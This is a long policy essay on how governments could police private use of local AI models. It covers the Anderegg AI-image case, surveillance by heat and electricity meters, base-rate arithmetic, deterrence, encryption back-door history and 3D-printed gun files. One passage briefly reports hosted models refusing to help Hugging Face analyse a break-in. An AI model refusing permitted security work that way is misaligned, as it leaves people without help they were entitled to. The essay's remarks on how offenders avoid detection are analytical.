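The US Constitution limits what the law can do about private possession. The leading case on local models is *United States v. Anderegg*, which concerns Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer whose laptop police seized. According to a 2026 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, prosecutors allege that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on a personal laptop, added software that let it produce sexual images, and used it to make realistic pictures of children. Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images, distributing them, sending them to a minor and possessing them. They concede that the images do not show any real child.

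The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. The judges had to apply a line of Supreme Court decisions to AI images. The full opinion, reproduced in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), discusses those decisions in detail.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which arose after police found obscene films in a man's home, the Supreme Court held that a state may regulate the trade in obscene material but may not punish "mere possession by the individual in the privacy of his own home". In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban home possession of sexual images of real children, because such a ban protects the victims and shrinks the market for abusing them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images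 of children that applied even if the images were not obscene and involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers obscene images even if the child does not exist, and prosecutors used that law against Anderegg.

The Seventh Circuit therefore had to decide whether to treat obscene images of imaginary children like Stanley's films or like Osborne's photographs. The government argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would reduce the market for real ones, and that realistic fakes make it hard to prove that any picture shows a real child. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that a lower court could not overrule it. The 2002 decision had allowed for the possibility that the government could prove a much stronger link between artificial images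 and abuse, but the government repeated its old arguments without new evidence. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

The government also argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court answered that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Someone who runs a model at home therefore does not lose the protection of the home merely because they downloaded it.

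The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces production and distribution charges, each carrying 5 to 20 years in prison, so he could go to prison for making the same pictures that the court says a person may keep at home. The appeal did not decide whether *Stanley* also protects private creation. The decision also does not clearly help someone who trains a model on photographs of a real child, because the Supreme Court in 2002 treated altered pictures of real children separately, as closer to the images that states may ban.

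Other appeals courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit. The Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children (*United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reproduced by Counsel Stack). That case was about receiving images, so it does not directly conflict with the Seventh Circuit's ruling. Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* asked the Supreme Court for guidance, and *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Court to clarify the law.

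An American ban on possessing a dangerous model would raise the question of whether *Stanley* protects keeping one at home. The decision rests on a right to read and watch what one likes at home, and it left governments free to ban possession of guns and drugs. It also allowed that compelling reasons might justify banning possession of some written or recorded material, such as information that could be used to injure the United States. If courts treat weights as speech, a model shown to help novices build a biological weapon would fit that exception better than an image does.

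### How the police learn of an offence

Investigators found Anderegg through an Instagram message, not through the laptop. According to the government, Anderegg sent images to a minor in a direct message and explained how Stable Diffusion had produced them. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the message to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in October 2023. It would have had nothing to report if Anderegg had not sent anything. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant and searched the home and its devices.

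Online storage can expose files that their owner never meant to share. Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) describes a man serving ten years in prison who tried to exclude evidence from a Dropbox account and lost in the Seventh Circuit in May. Dropbox had alerted the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026), the man argued that Dropbox's cooperation with the center made this a government search, because courts have treated the center as part of the government. The judges were sceptical. Appeals courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms counts as consent to such searches, but for now an offender who makes images offline and backs them up online runs a real risk of being caught.

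Payments also leave records, because a person who sells images or buys an adapted model usually has to use a bank, a payment company or a cryptocurrency exchange. Someone who uses free software to make pictures for private use makes no payment that could be traced.

Some cases start with a partner, a repair technician or, as with the Topeka man, an IT professional who notices the files. Others start when police seize a computer over an unrelated crime. Police can learn a good deal from a seized computer, because several popular image programs save the prompt inside each picture unless the user turns this off, and chat programs often keep a history.

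All of these routes work better for pictures than for text, because people trade pictures, show them off and use them to threaten their victims. Someone who asks a local model how to grow a pathogen has no reason to send the answer to anyone.

### Heat, electricity and the walls of a house

A graphics card uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so the police might hope to detect AI use from outside the home. American police tried this with indoor cannabis farms, and the resulting court cases show what police may do without a warrant.

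The US Supreme Court case *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) began when a federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, two officers in a parked car pointed a thermal camera at his house for a few minutes. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building and the neighbouring homes. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

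The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the thermal scan was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The government objected that the camera had measured only heat on the outside of the walls and revealed nothing intimate. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that in a home "all details are intimate details". Police normally need a warrant before they use a device to learn something they could otherwise have learned only by entering the home, if the public does not generally use that device. The rule may weaken as more people use such devices, since anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

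Electricity meters can reveal more about a home than a thermal camera can. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (Seventh Circuit, 2018), a city-owned electricity company in Illinois recorded each home's use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. Appliances draw power in recognisable patterns, so such data can suggest when people sleep, when they are out and whether they have grow lights. The court held that collecting the data was a search. It rejected the argument that residents had given up their privacy by buying electricity, since they had no real choice.

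But the court also held that the search was reasonable without a warrant. The city collected the data to run its grid, its employees were not looking for crimes, and its policy kept the data from the police unless they had a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave officials outside the utility easier access to the data.

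Sacramento's public utility did give police that access. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that represented the people who sued, police asked the utility several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy users and suspicious patterns. Over more than a decade, the utility sent police more than 33,000 tips, about one for every 20 customers, although some homes may have come up more than once. Ban the Cams' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) reports that police had targeted one of the plaintiffs for using a lot of electricity, which powered medical equipment.

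In *Asian American Liberation Network v. Sacramento Municipal Utility District* (2026), the Sacramento County Superior Court ordered the utility to stop giving police customer data by postal area unless there was an ongoing investigation. The judge found that routine requests covering whole districts did not count as ongoing investigations. The plaintiffs won under a California privacy statute. The judge rejected their claim that the programme also violated the state constitution's rule on searches and denied the claims against the city, so residents of a state without such a statute might well lose a similar case.

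Even with full access to electricity meters, the police would learn very little about AI use. A cannabis grower who runs ten 1,000-watt lamps for 12 hours a day uses 120 kilowatt-hours, about four times what an average American home uses in a day. A gaming card running at 575 watts for three hours uses 1.7 kilowatt-hours, or about 6 per cent of the average home's daily total. If the card took five seconds to make a picture, it could make about 13,000 in 18 hours with about 10 kilowatt-hours, a third of the home's daily total. Spread over a few months, that electricity use would be indistinguishable from ordinary household use such as laundry and cooking.

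Download records would be more informative than heat. Police might ask a website for the names of everyone who had downloaded a certain model, but a recent Supreme Court decision may limit such requests. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the court held in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026 that police had carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location data from Google. They had used a geofence warrant, which is a demand to a company for data on every phone that was near a given place. The court left lower courts to decide whether such a warrant is specific enough.

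The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that an earlier ruling covered days or months of location records, while *Chatrie* involved only a few hours. Neither case settles whether a list of downloads deserves the same protection, but a request to identify everyone who downloaded a model closely resembles a geofence warrant.

### Why screening every home fails

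Suppose the courts allowed the police to screen every home using electricity data, internet traffic or some future sensor. In a city of 1 million homes, 100 contain someone who uses a local model for a serious crime. Suppose also that the screen catches 90 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other homes, which is far more accurate than anything the police could build from electricity data.

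| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with an offender | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other homes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All homes | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged home contains an offender is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent,

or about 1 in 112. The screen is quite accurate, but innocent homes outnumber the others by almost 10,000 to one, so a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the offenders do. This is known as the base-rate problem. A screen that caught every offender would barely help, because it would add only ten correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about 1 innocent home in 11,000.

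Searching all the flagged homes would also occupy about 115 officers full time for a year, if each search took 20 hours of police work, including examining the computers. They would search 9,999 innocent households to find 90 offenders. A judge should refuse the warrants anyway, because American law requires probable cause, and a chance below 1 per cent falls far short of that.

A second screen of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's, leaving 81 offenders and about 100 innocent homes. In practice the errors would overlap. A household whose electricity use looks suspicious because two teenagers play games all evening will probably also show up on a heat sensor and download a lot of data.

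Tips avoid most of this problem because they start with information that already distinguishes one person from everyone else. Meta's report on Anderegg's account described the images and the conversation. If half of such reports led to an offender, the police would need only 180 searches to find the same 90 people.

By the same arithmetic, a list of everyone who downloaded a popular general model such as gpt-oss-120b would be as useless as the electricity screen. But an adapted model that reproduces the face of a known abuse victim may have only a few hundred downloads, nearly all by people the police have good reason to investigate. Once the British offence takes effect, obtaining such a list by warrant may be one of the offence's most productive uses.

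### Deterrence when few offenders get caught

If most private use stays hidden, the threat of punishment has to do most of the work. In the standard economic account of crime, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a rational offender weighs the gain against the expected punishment:

*expected punishment = chance of conviction × length of sentence*

A five-year sentence amounts to an expected 18 days in prison if the chance of conviction is 1 per cent, and a year if the chance is 20 per cent. To reach an expected year at 1 per cent, a legislature would have to raise the sentence to 100 years.

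Real offenders respond even less to long sentences than this formula implies. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Parliaments can easily raise maximum sentences, but for crimes on home computers this would probably achieve little. Funding investigators to follow up reports would do more.

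Repetition works in the police's favour. If each act carries an independent chance *p* of exposing the offender, the chance of getting caught at least once in *n* acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each act of sharing carries a 1 per cent chance of exposure, someone who shares 100 images has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed. People who trade images or blackmail victims therefore run a serious risk over time. The risk stays low for a person who never shares anything, because *p* is then close to zero however many images that person makes.

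A criminal law can change many people's behaviour even if it is rarely enforced. Most people obey laws that nobody checks, and a teenager who thinks of a fake nude as a joke may stop after learning that it is a crime. App stores and payment companies that might tolerate a distasteful product also have a strong reason to drop an illegal one. Suppliers are easier to deter than private users because they have to advertise to find customers, and the police can find them through those advertisements.

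If millions of people break a law and the police catch a few hundred, the police or their informants in effect choose whom to punish. A ban on possessing a popular general model would create this problem at once, but an offence limited to models adapted for child abuse would not, because few people have such a model and hardly anyone has one by accident.

### When punishment comes too late

Punishment after the event suits image abuse fairly well, although it cannot undo the harm to the first victim. Arresting the former school vendor in Georgia earlier would have spared some of the victims. These offenders usually want to keep living ordinary lives, so prison is a real threat to them. Police can also use a seized computer to identify children, warn families and have copies taken down.

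Policing and the threat of punishment work less well against an attack that could kill thousands of people. The attacker may need to succeed only once, so the police may not get repeated chances to catch them over a series of smaller crimes. Some terrorists expect to die, so no sentence would deter them. Deterring nine out of ten would-be offenders is tolerable for fraud, but the tenth could be disastrous if the crime is spreading a contagious disease. Courts also cannot punish someone who killed 10,000 people much more severely than someone who killed ten.

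Criminal law punishes preparation for an attack. Many countries make it a serious crime to develop or possess a biological weapon, and the American offence carries up to life in prison. Britain also punishes people who, without a reasonable excuse, keep information likely to be useful to a terrorist. These offences apply to someone who uses a local model to prepare an attack, so police can arrest them before anyone gets hurt.

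A narrow offence of possessing a model fine-tuned for weapons work could let the police charge a suspect without waiting for evidence of a finished weapon. For example, they might find such a model on a customer's computer after a laboratory supplier reported a strange order. The police would still need the supplier's report first, because the offence would not help them find an attacker whom nobody had noticed.

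## What the fight over encryption shows

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since the early 1990s, ordinary people have been able to run strong encryption on their own computers, and governments have looked for ways to read what it protects. They have tried a chip with a built-in backdoor (the Clipper chip), required export licences for software, issued orders to Apple and planned to scan messages on people's phones. Opponents of controls on private computing often cite this history, as Nvidia did when it compared built-in chip controls to the Clipper chip.

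### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more private while meeting the needs of the police. Manufacturers would put the chip in telephones to encrypt calls strongly, and the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow.

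According to a defence of Clipper that Godwin (1994) circulated, each chip had its own 80-bit key, split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury so that neither held the whole key. A computer can split a key this way by choosing 80 random bits as the first part and using the second part to record, bit by bit, whether the key matches the first. Someone who stole only one part would still have to try up to 2⁸⁰ keys, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

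A wiretap would have worked in four steps:

1. Two telephones agreed on a fresh key for the call, called the session key.
2. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own permanent key and sent it at the start of the call, along with the chip's serial number.
3. Police with legal authority recorded the call and gave the serial number to both agencies.
4. The police combined the two parts of the chip's key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

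*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by Matt Blaze, explains that key escrow would let the police unscramble a call however strong the call's encryption was. But in 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to keep the encryption and defeat the escrow. The receiving chip checked that the copy of the session key looked genuine, but the check had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false copies until one passed. According to The New York Times (1994), the flaw let two people hold a conversation that the police could not unscramble, but it did not let outsiders listen in. NIST (1994) replied that the design still met its basic objective and stressed that nobody had to use it.

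Buyers had little reason to want Clipper. It added to the price of a telephone, and its cipher was secret, so outside experts could not check it properly. Foreign customers were unlikely to choose a product whose keys the American government held. Escrow did not help the user either, since someone whose call fails can dial again and does not need a spare key. A company that loses the key to its stored files does need a spare, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that people had begun to call such backups "escrow" too.

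In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip after hearing what it was. The Justice Department was its only large customer, and the programme had faded by 1996. Its supporters never gave a good explanation of why a criminal would buy a Clipper telephone while others were on sale. Industry executives suspected that the government would make the chip compulsory, and worried that a federal standard would be the first step.

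### Export controls and the right to publish code

The government had more power over exports. Until late 1996 American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to send it abroad. They could usually export software with 40-bit keys. There are only about 1.1 trillion such keys, and in August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one by trying them on about 120 workstations for eight days. The American version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, of which there are 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many.

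Fifteen years after the government abandoned most of its limits on encryption exports, many websites and browsers still supported the weak versions made to comply with them. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick these websites and browsers into falling back on the weak encryption and then break it.

The controls also reached individuals. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal investigators spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had published PGP's source code (the instructions as programmers write them) as a book, because the export rules did not cover print. In 1997 volunteers in Europe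 scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and turned them back into working software.

Two academics went to court over the licensing system's different treatment of books and files. One was Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

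Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also performs functions, which courts may consider when they judge a restriction. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The two cases therefore support a claim that code is speech, but do not establish that the government can never restrict it. Defense Distributed, which publishes designs for printed guns, later relied on a similar argument, and courts may yet have to apply it to model weights.

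By the time of the Junger decision, the Clinton administration had already dropped most limits on mass-market and freely published encryption. Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, who could offer the same encryption without a licence. Commercial pressure probably did at least as much as the lawsuits to end the controls.

### Apple and the FBI

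In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between guesses. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections.

That software would have left the phone's encryption intact but let the FBI guess the passcode at full speed. Each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so trying every four-digit code would take

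10,000 × 0.08 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Trying every six-character code made of digits and lower-case letters would take about five and a half years.

Apple refused, arguing that the same software would work on other phones and that every government would ask for it once it existed. In March the Justice Department dropped the case because an outside company had found another way into the phone. A senator later put the price at $900,000. A magistrate in New York had ruled for Apple in a separate drug case, but no appeals court ever decided whether a judge can order a company to break its own security. In 2018 the department's inspector general found that parts of the FBI had not properly looked for another method before the government went to court.

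### Britain's order to Apple

Britain chose a secret order instead of a public lawsuit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the ability to hand over data. According to FIPR's *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), the law bars companies from revealing such a notice, even to the US Congress. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received one.

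The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage only on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that month instead of building a way around it. British users who lost it went back to an older design in which Apple holds the keys to much of their data. The government thus got weaker protection for people in Britain without Apple having to build anything new. But court papers reported by Computer Weekly in August 2025 described an order that covered users everywhere, which withdrawal in one country could not satisfy.

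That month the United States announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Britain issued a second notice later in 2025, which reportedly applied only to customers in Britain. EFF (2025) objected that the narrower order was no better than the first. Apple filed a complaint against the second order in July 2026, CyberInsider reports, while the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International continued their own case.

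The government had refused to admit that any notice existed, but on 19 November 2026 three judges confirmed in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that ministers had served one on Apple. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal found confirming it would give adversaries no information they could not already find elsewhere. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

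### Scanning on the user's device

End-to-end encryption locks a message on the sender's device and unlocks it only on the recipient's, so the company carrying it cannot read it. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking the content on the device before encryption. A program calculates a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint still matches after someone crops or compresses the picture.

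Apple announced such a system in August 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud. The system would have flagged an account to Apple's staff only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and made pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Security experts also warned that a government could demand additions to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

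The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that could have required companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Governments argued about it for more than three years. TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes how they agreed in November 2025 to make scanning voluntary. A separate temporary law, which had allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily, expired in April 2026. Its replacement, the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

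The permanent law was still unsettled in early December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of it too. Parliament wanted searches to be approved in advance and limited to particular users and known images. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for new images and for adults grooming children as well.

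A leaked document showed that the Irish presidency of the Council had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption in voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could permit scanning on the device. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the governments' plans. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation urged a deal without delay, O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considered that far from certain.

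Home AI makes this dispute harder to settle. Fingerprint matching cannot detect a picture newly generated on a gaming card until an analyst finds a copy and adds it to the list of known images. To detect it the first time it is sent, a phone would need software that can classify unfamiliar pictures, which would also flag some innocent ones, such as a family's holiday photographs.

### The arguments for and against a way in

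*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson and 14 other security experts, including Blaze, gives the fullest technical case against guaranteed access for the police. Good systems now delete the key to each message soon after use, so that a later theft reveals little. Guaranteed access would mean keeping those keys or copies of them. It would also make software more complicated, leaving more mistakes for attackers to find. Whoever held the keys would become a target worth years of effort. And if one government had access, it is hard to see how a company could refuse it to others.

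Outsiders have gained access to phone companies' wiretapping systems. In 2004 and 2005 unknown attackers used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. Even the European Union's scanning regulation acknowledges that malicious outsiders could exploit any weakening of encryption.

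Privacy would matter even if the keys could never leak. People behave differently when they think someone may be listening, and a victim of abuse, for example, may decide not to write to a lawyer. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because Telegram could not comply without weakening protection for all its users.

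Opponents of access also argue that criminals would just switch to foreign tools. A 2016 survey by Bruce Schneier and colleagues found 865 encryption products, about two-thirds of them from outside the United States. But many offenders use whatever came with their phone. Two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew a scheme for access existed. Serious gangs are more careful. Tens of thousands of people bought encrypted phones from EncroChat, many of them to organise drug deals, until French and Dutch police hacked the network in 2020. Access to mainstream services would therefore help police catch careless offenders more than organised ones.

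The case for access to encrypted data starts from search warrants. A British government spokesperson, quoted by Martin, points out that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car and asks why online data should be different. Encryption can keep the best evidence from investigators even when everyone agrees the search is justified. It can also prevent a case from starting. Meta reported Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin man with AI-made abuse images, because it could examine an Instagram message. If that message had been end-to-end encrypted, Meta would probably have learned nothing unless the recipient complained.

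The size of the problem is less clear. The FBI told Congress that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 devices in one year, but admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. The true figure was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000. Police can also hack a particular suspect's device, as they did with EncroChat. Hacking is expensive and gives police a reason to leave security flaws unfixed, but it does not require every phone to have the same weakness.

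On balance, the security argument is stronger. A warrant gives police the right to search for evidence, but it has never guaranteed that they could read what they found. The argument from warrants shows that police have a legitimate need, but not that meeting it is worth exposing millions of people who are not under suspicion. The argument is stronger for stored backups, where companies held the keys for years and many still do, than for private messages.

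### How far local AI resembles encryption

Like PGP, an open-weight model is a file that anyone can copy, that most people use lawfully, and that nobody can recall once it has spread. In both cases, governments looked for a point of control because they could not watch the user.

Encryption programs are much easier to make than capable AI models. One programmer wrote PGP, and a competent student can write a working encryption program from a textbook, so a ban on publishing one program withholds very little. Training a capable model takes a data centre and trillions of tokens of text, so a developer who keeps the weights private withholds something that few others can reproduce. Nobody could get round an export rule by printing the weights. At one character per 4-bit weight and 3,000 characters a page, a 27-billion-weight model would fill 9 million pages. The same model fits easily on a memory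 stick, however, so the difficulty of reproducing it limits its spread only until the weights are published.

Encryption hides information that somebody already has, while a model can give people an ability they lacked, such as making a convincing fake of a classmate. The distinction is not perfect. Ransomware gangs use encryption to lock a hospital's files and demand payment, and a local model protects its user's privacy by letting them ask about an illness or a failing marriage without telling a company. But a rule can limit what a model is able to do without anyone reading what people ask it.

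Perhaps the most important difference is that a stolen key to a messaging service's built-in access leaves people who did nothing wrong worse off than if the access had never existed, because the thief can read their messages. But if someone defeats a filter that kept dangerous biology out of a model, they get the model they would have had without the filter, and everyone else's conversations stay as private as before. A filter can therefore be worth having even if it stops only some people.

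Limits on models can still harm bystanders in another way, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it analyse a break-in. This is a reason to keep the limits narrow, but it is far from proof that a limit on one model weakens all the others, as a shared back door would.

The argument from warrants also works differently for local AI. When people run models at home, police can still seize the computer with a warrant, but companies lose their routine monitoring of everyone, which never depended on one. A government that wanted to restore that monitoring at home would be asking for much more than it asked of Apple, because it would be watching people before it suspected them of anything.

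Even when police have a warrant, someone who keeps an illegal model on a home computer can encrypt the disk, which makes illegal possession hard to prove. British law makes it a crime to refuse to hand over a password after a formal demand, with up to five years in prison in cases of child indecency. American courts disagree about whether the right not to incriminate oneself protects the password. In both countries, a demand for a password affects only the suspect who receives it.

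### Chip controls and release rules compared

Most of the case against back doors also applies to a chip that blocks forbidden models or shuts down without a valid licence. The manufacturer's signing key would be as tempting a target as Clipper's store of keys, and other governments would ask for the same power. An operating system that searched the disk for forbidden weights would raise concerns about who could add to the list of banned files, as client-side scanning does. The British case also suggests that if a government could give chip makers secret orders, owners might not find out that an update had changed what their computers would run.

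The argument about foreign tools applies less well to chips, because anyone can download a messaging app from another country but hardly anyone can make a graphics card. A compulsory chip control would therefore be harder to avoid than Clipper was, at least for people buying new cards. This would make it more effective but also more dangerous, since owners who distrusted it would have no alternative. These objections are much weaker against a location check on data-centre chips.

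Rules on releasing models mostly avoid the objections based on security and privacy. A developer who tests a model before publishing it, or leaves some biology papers out of its training data, does not read anyone's messages or add a weakness to anyone's computer. The model will lack some abilities, which is a real loss to users, but they can see that loss and argue about it, whereas the victims of a stolen key may never find out about the theft.

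Two of the old objections do apply to release rules. Bernstein and Junger's applies because a duty to get permission before publishing looks very much like the licences they challenged. The other is foreign competition, which made American encryption controls pointless within a few years, once programmers elsewhere offered equally good products. A release rule is more likely to work because few organisations can train a strong model, but its success would still depend on what Chinese developers publish.

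## What rules on 3D-printed firearms show

A design file for a gun lets a person make a weapon at home, so printed firearms are a closer precedent for dangerous AI models than encryption is. A 3D printer builds objects from thin layers of plastic and can make a toy as easily as part of a pistol. American lawmakers have tried to stop people from printing guns by regulating the design files, the gun parts and the people who make guns. In 2026, two states also passed laws on the printers.

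### From a file to a weapon

Printing a gun takes five steps:

1. A designer draws the parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software.
2. The designer saves each shape, usually as an STL file, which describes its surface as thousands of small triangles.
3. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into layers and turns them into movement instructions, or G-code.
4. The printer follows the instructions and builds the part.
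5. The maker fits the printed parts together with metal ones, such as a barrel and springs.

Federal law treats one part, the frame or receiver that holds the firing mechanism, as the firearm. Buyers can usually order the other parts without a background check, so someone who prints the frame avoids the check. The finished gun also has no serial number for the police to trace. People can also make such "ghost guns" without a printer, from kits of nearly finished parts or with a computer-controlled milling machine.

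In 2023, police told federal authorities about nearly 27,500 home-made guns they had recovered in crimes, compared with only about 1,600 six years earlier, according to a Justice Department report cited in PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide...* (2026) cites another federal count, of about 45,240 suspected home-made guns found at potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021. Neither count separates printed guns from those made in other ways, and some of the rise may come from police learning to recognise and report such guns.

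Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, counted printed guns separately and found that recoveries rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). The percentage is so high partly because the starting number was low. Police in about 20 cities found just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024.

Individual cases can also mislead. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's printer bill, cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 firearms. But 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, which suggests they were made in a factory, since a printed gun normally has no number to remove. Everytown's *Leading the Way* has a better example of home printing, an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns.

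### Rules on design files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the company to take the files down, because posting them online might amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. The company complied, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

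Defense Distributed sued in 2015, using free-speech arguments like those of Bernstein and Junger. It lost the early rulings, but in 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let it publish its files. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the files from going online that summer and declared the deal illegal in 2019. The government later moved such files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online.

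In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general separately ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents, and the company switched to mailing them to customers on memory sticks. That November, the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey a digital model that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020, but it now screens visitors to exclude anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

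The company's challenge to New Jersey took nearly eight years, partly because courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed about which should hear it. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled for the state on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). It rejected the claim that all computer code is speech and held that a publisher seeking constitutional protection must show that a particular use of the code communicates ideas. Under its test, judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and for what purpose.

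Krause, who wrote the opinion, compared code with an aeronautical chart, which courts treat as a product even though it conveys information. A programmer can learn from ransomware, but that does not give anyone a right to distribute it.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the decision also improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code that judges consider expressive.

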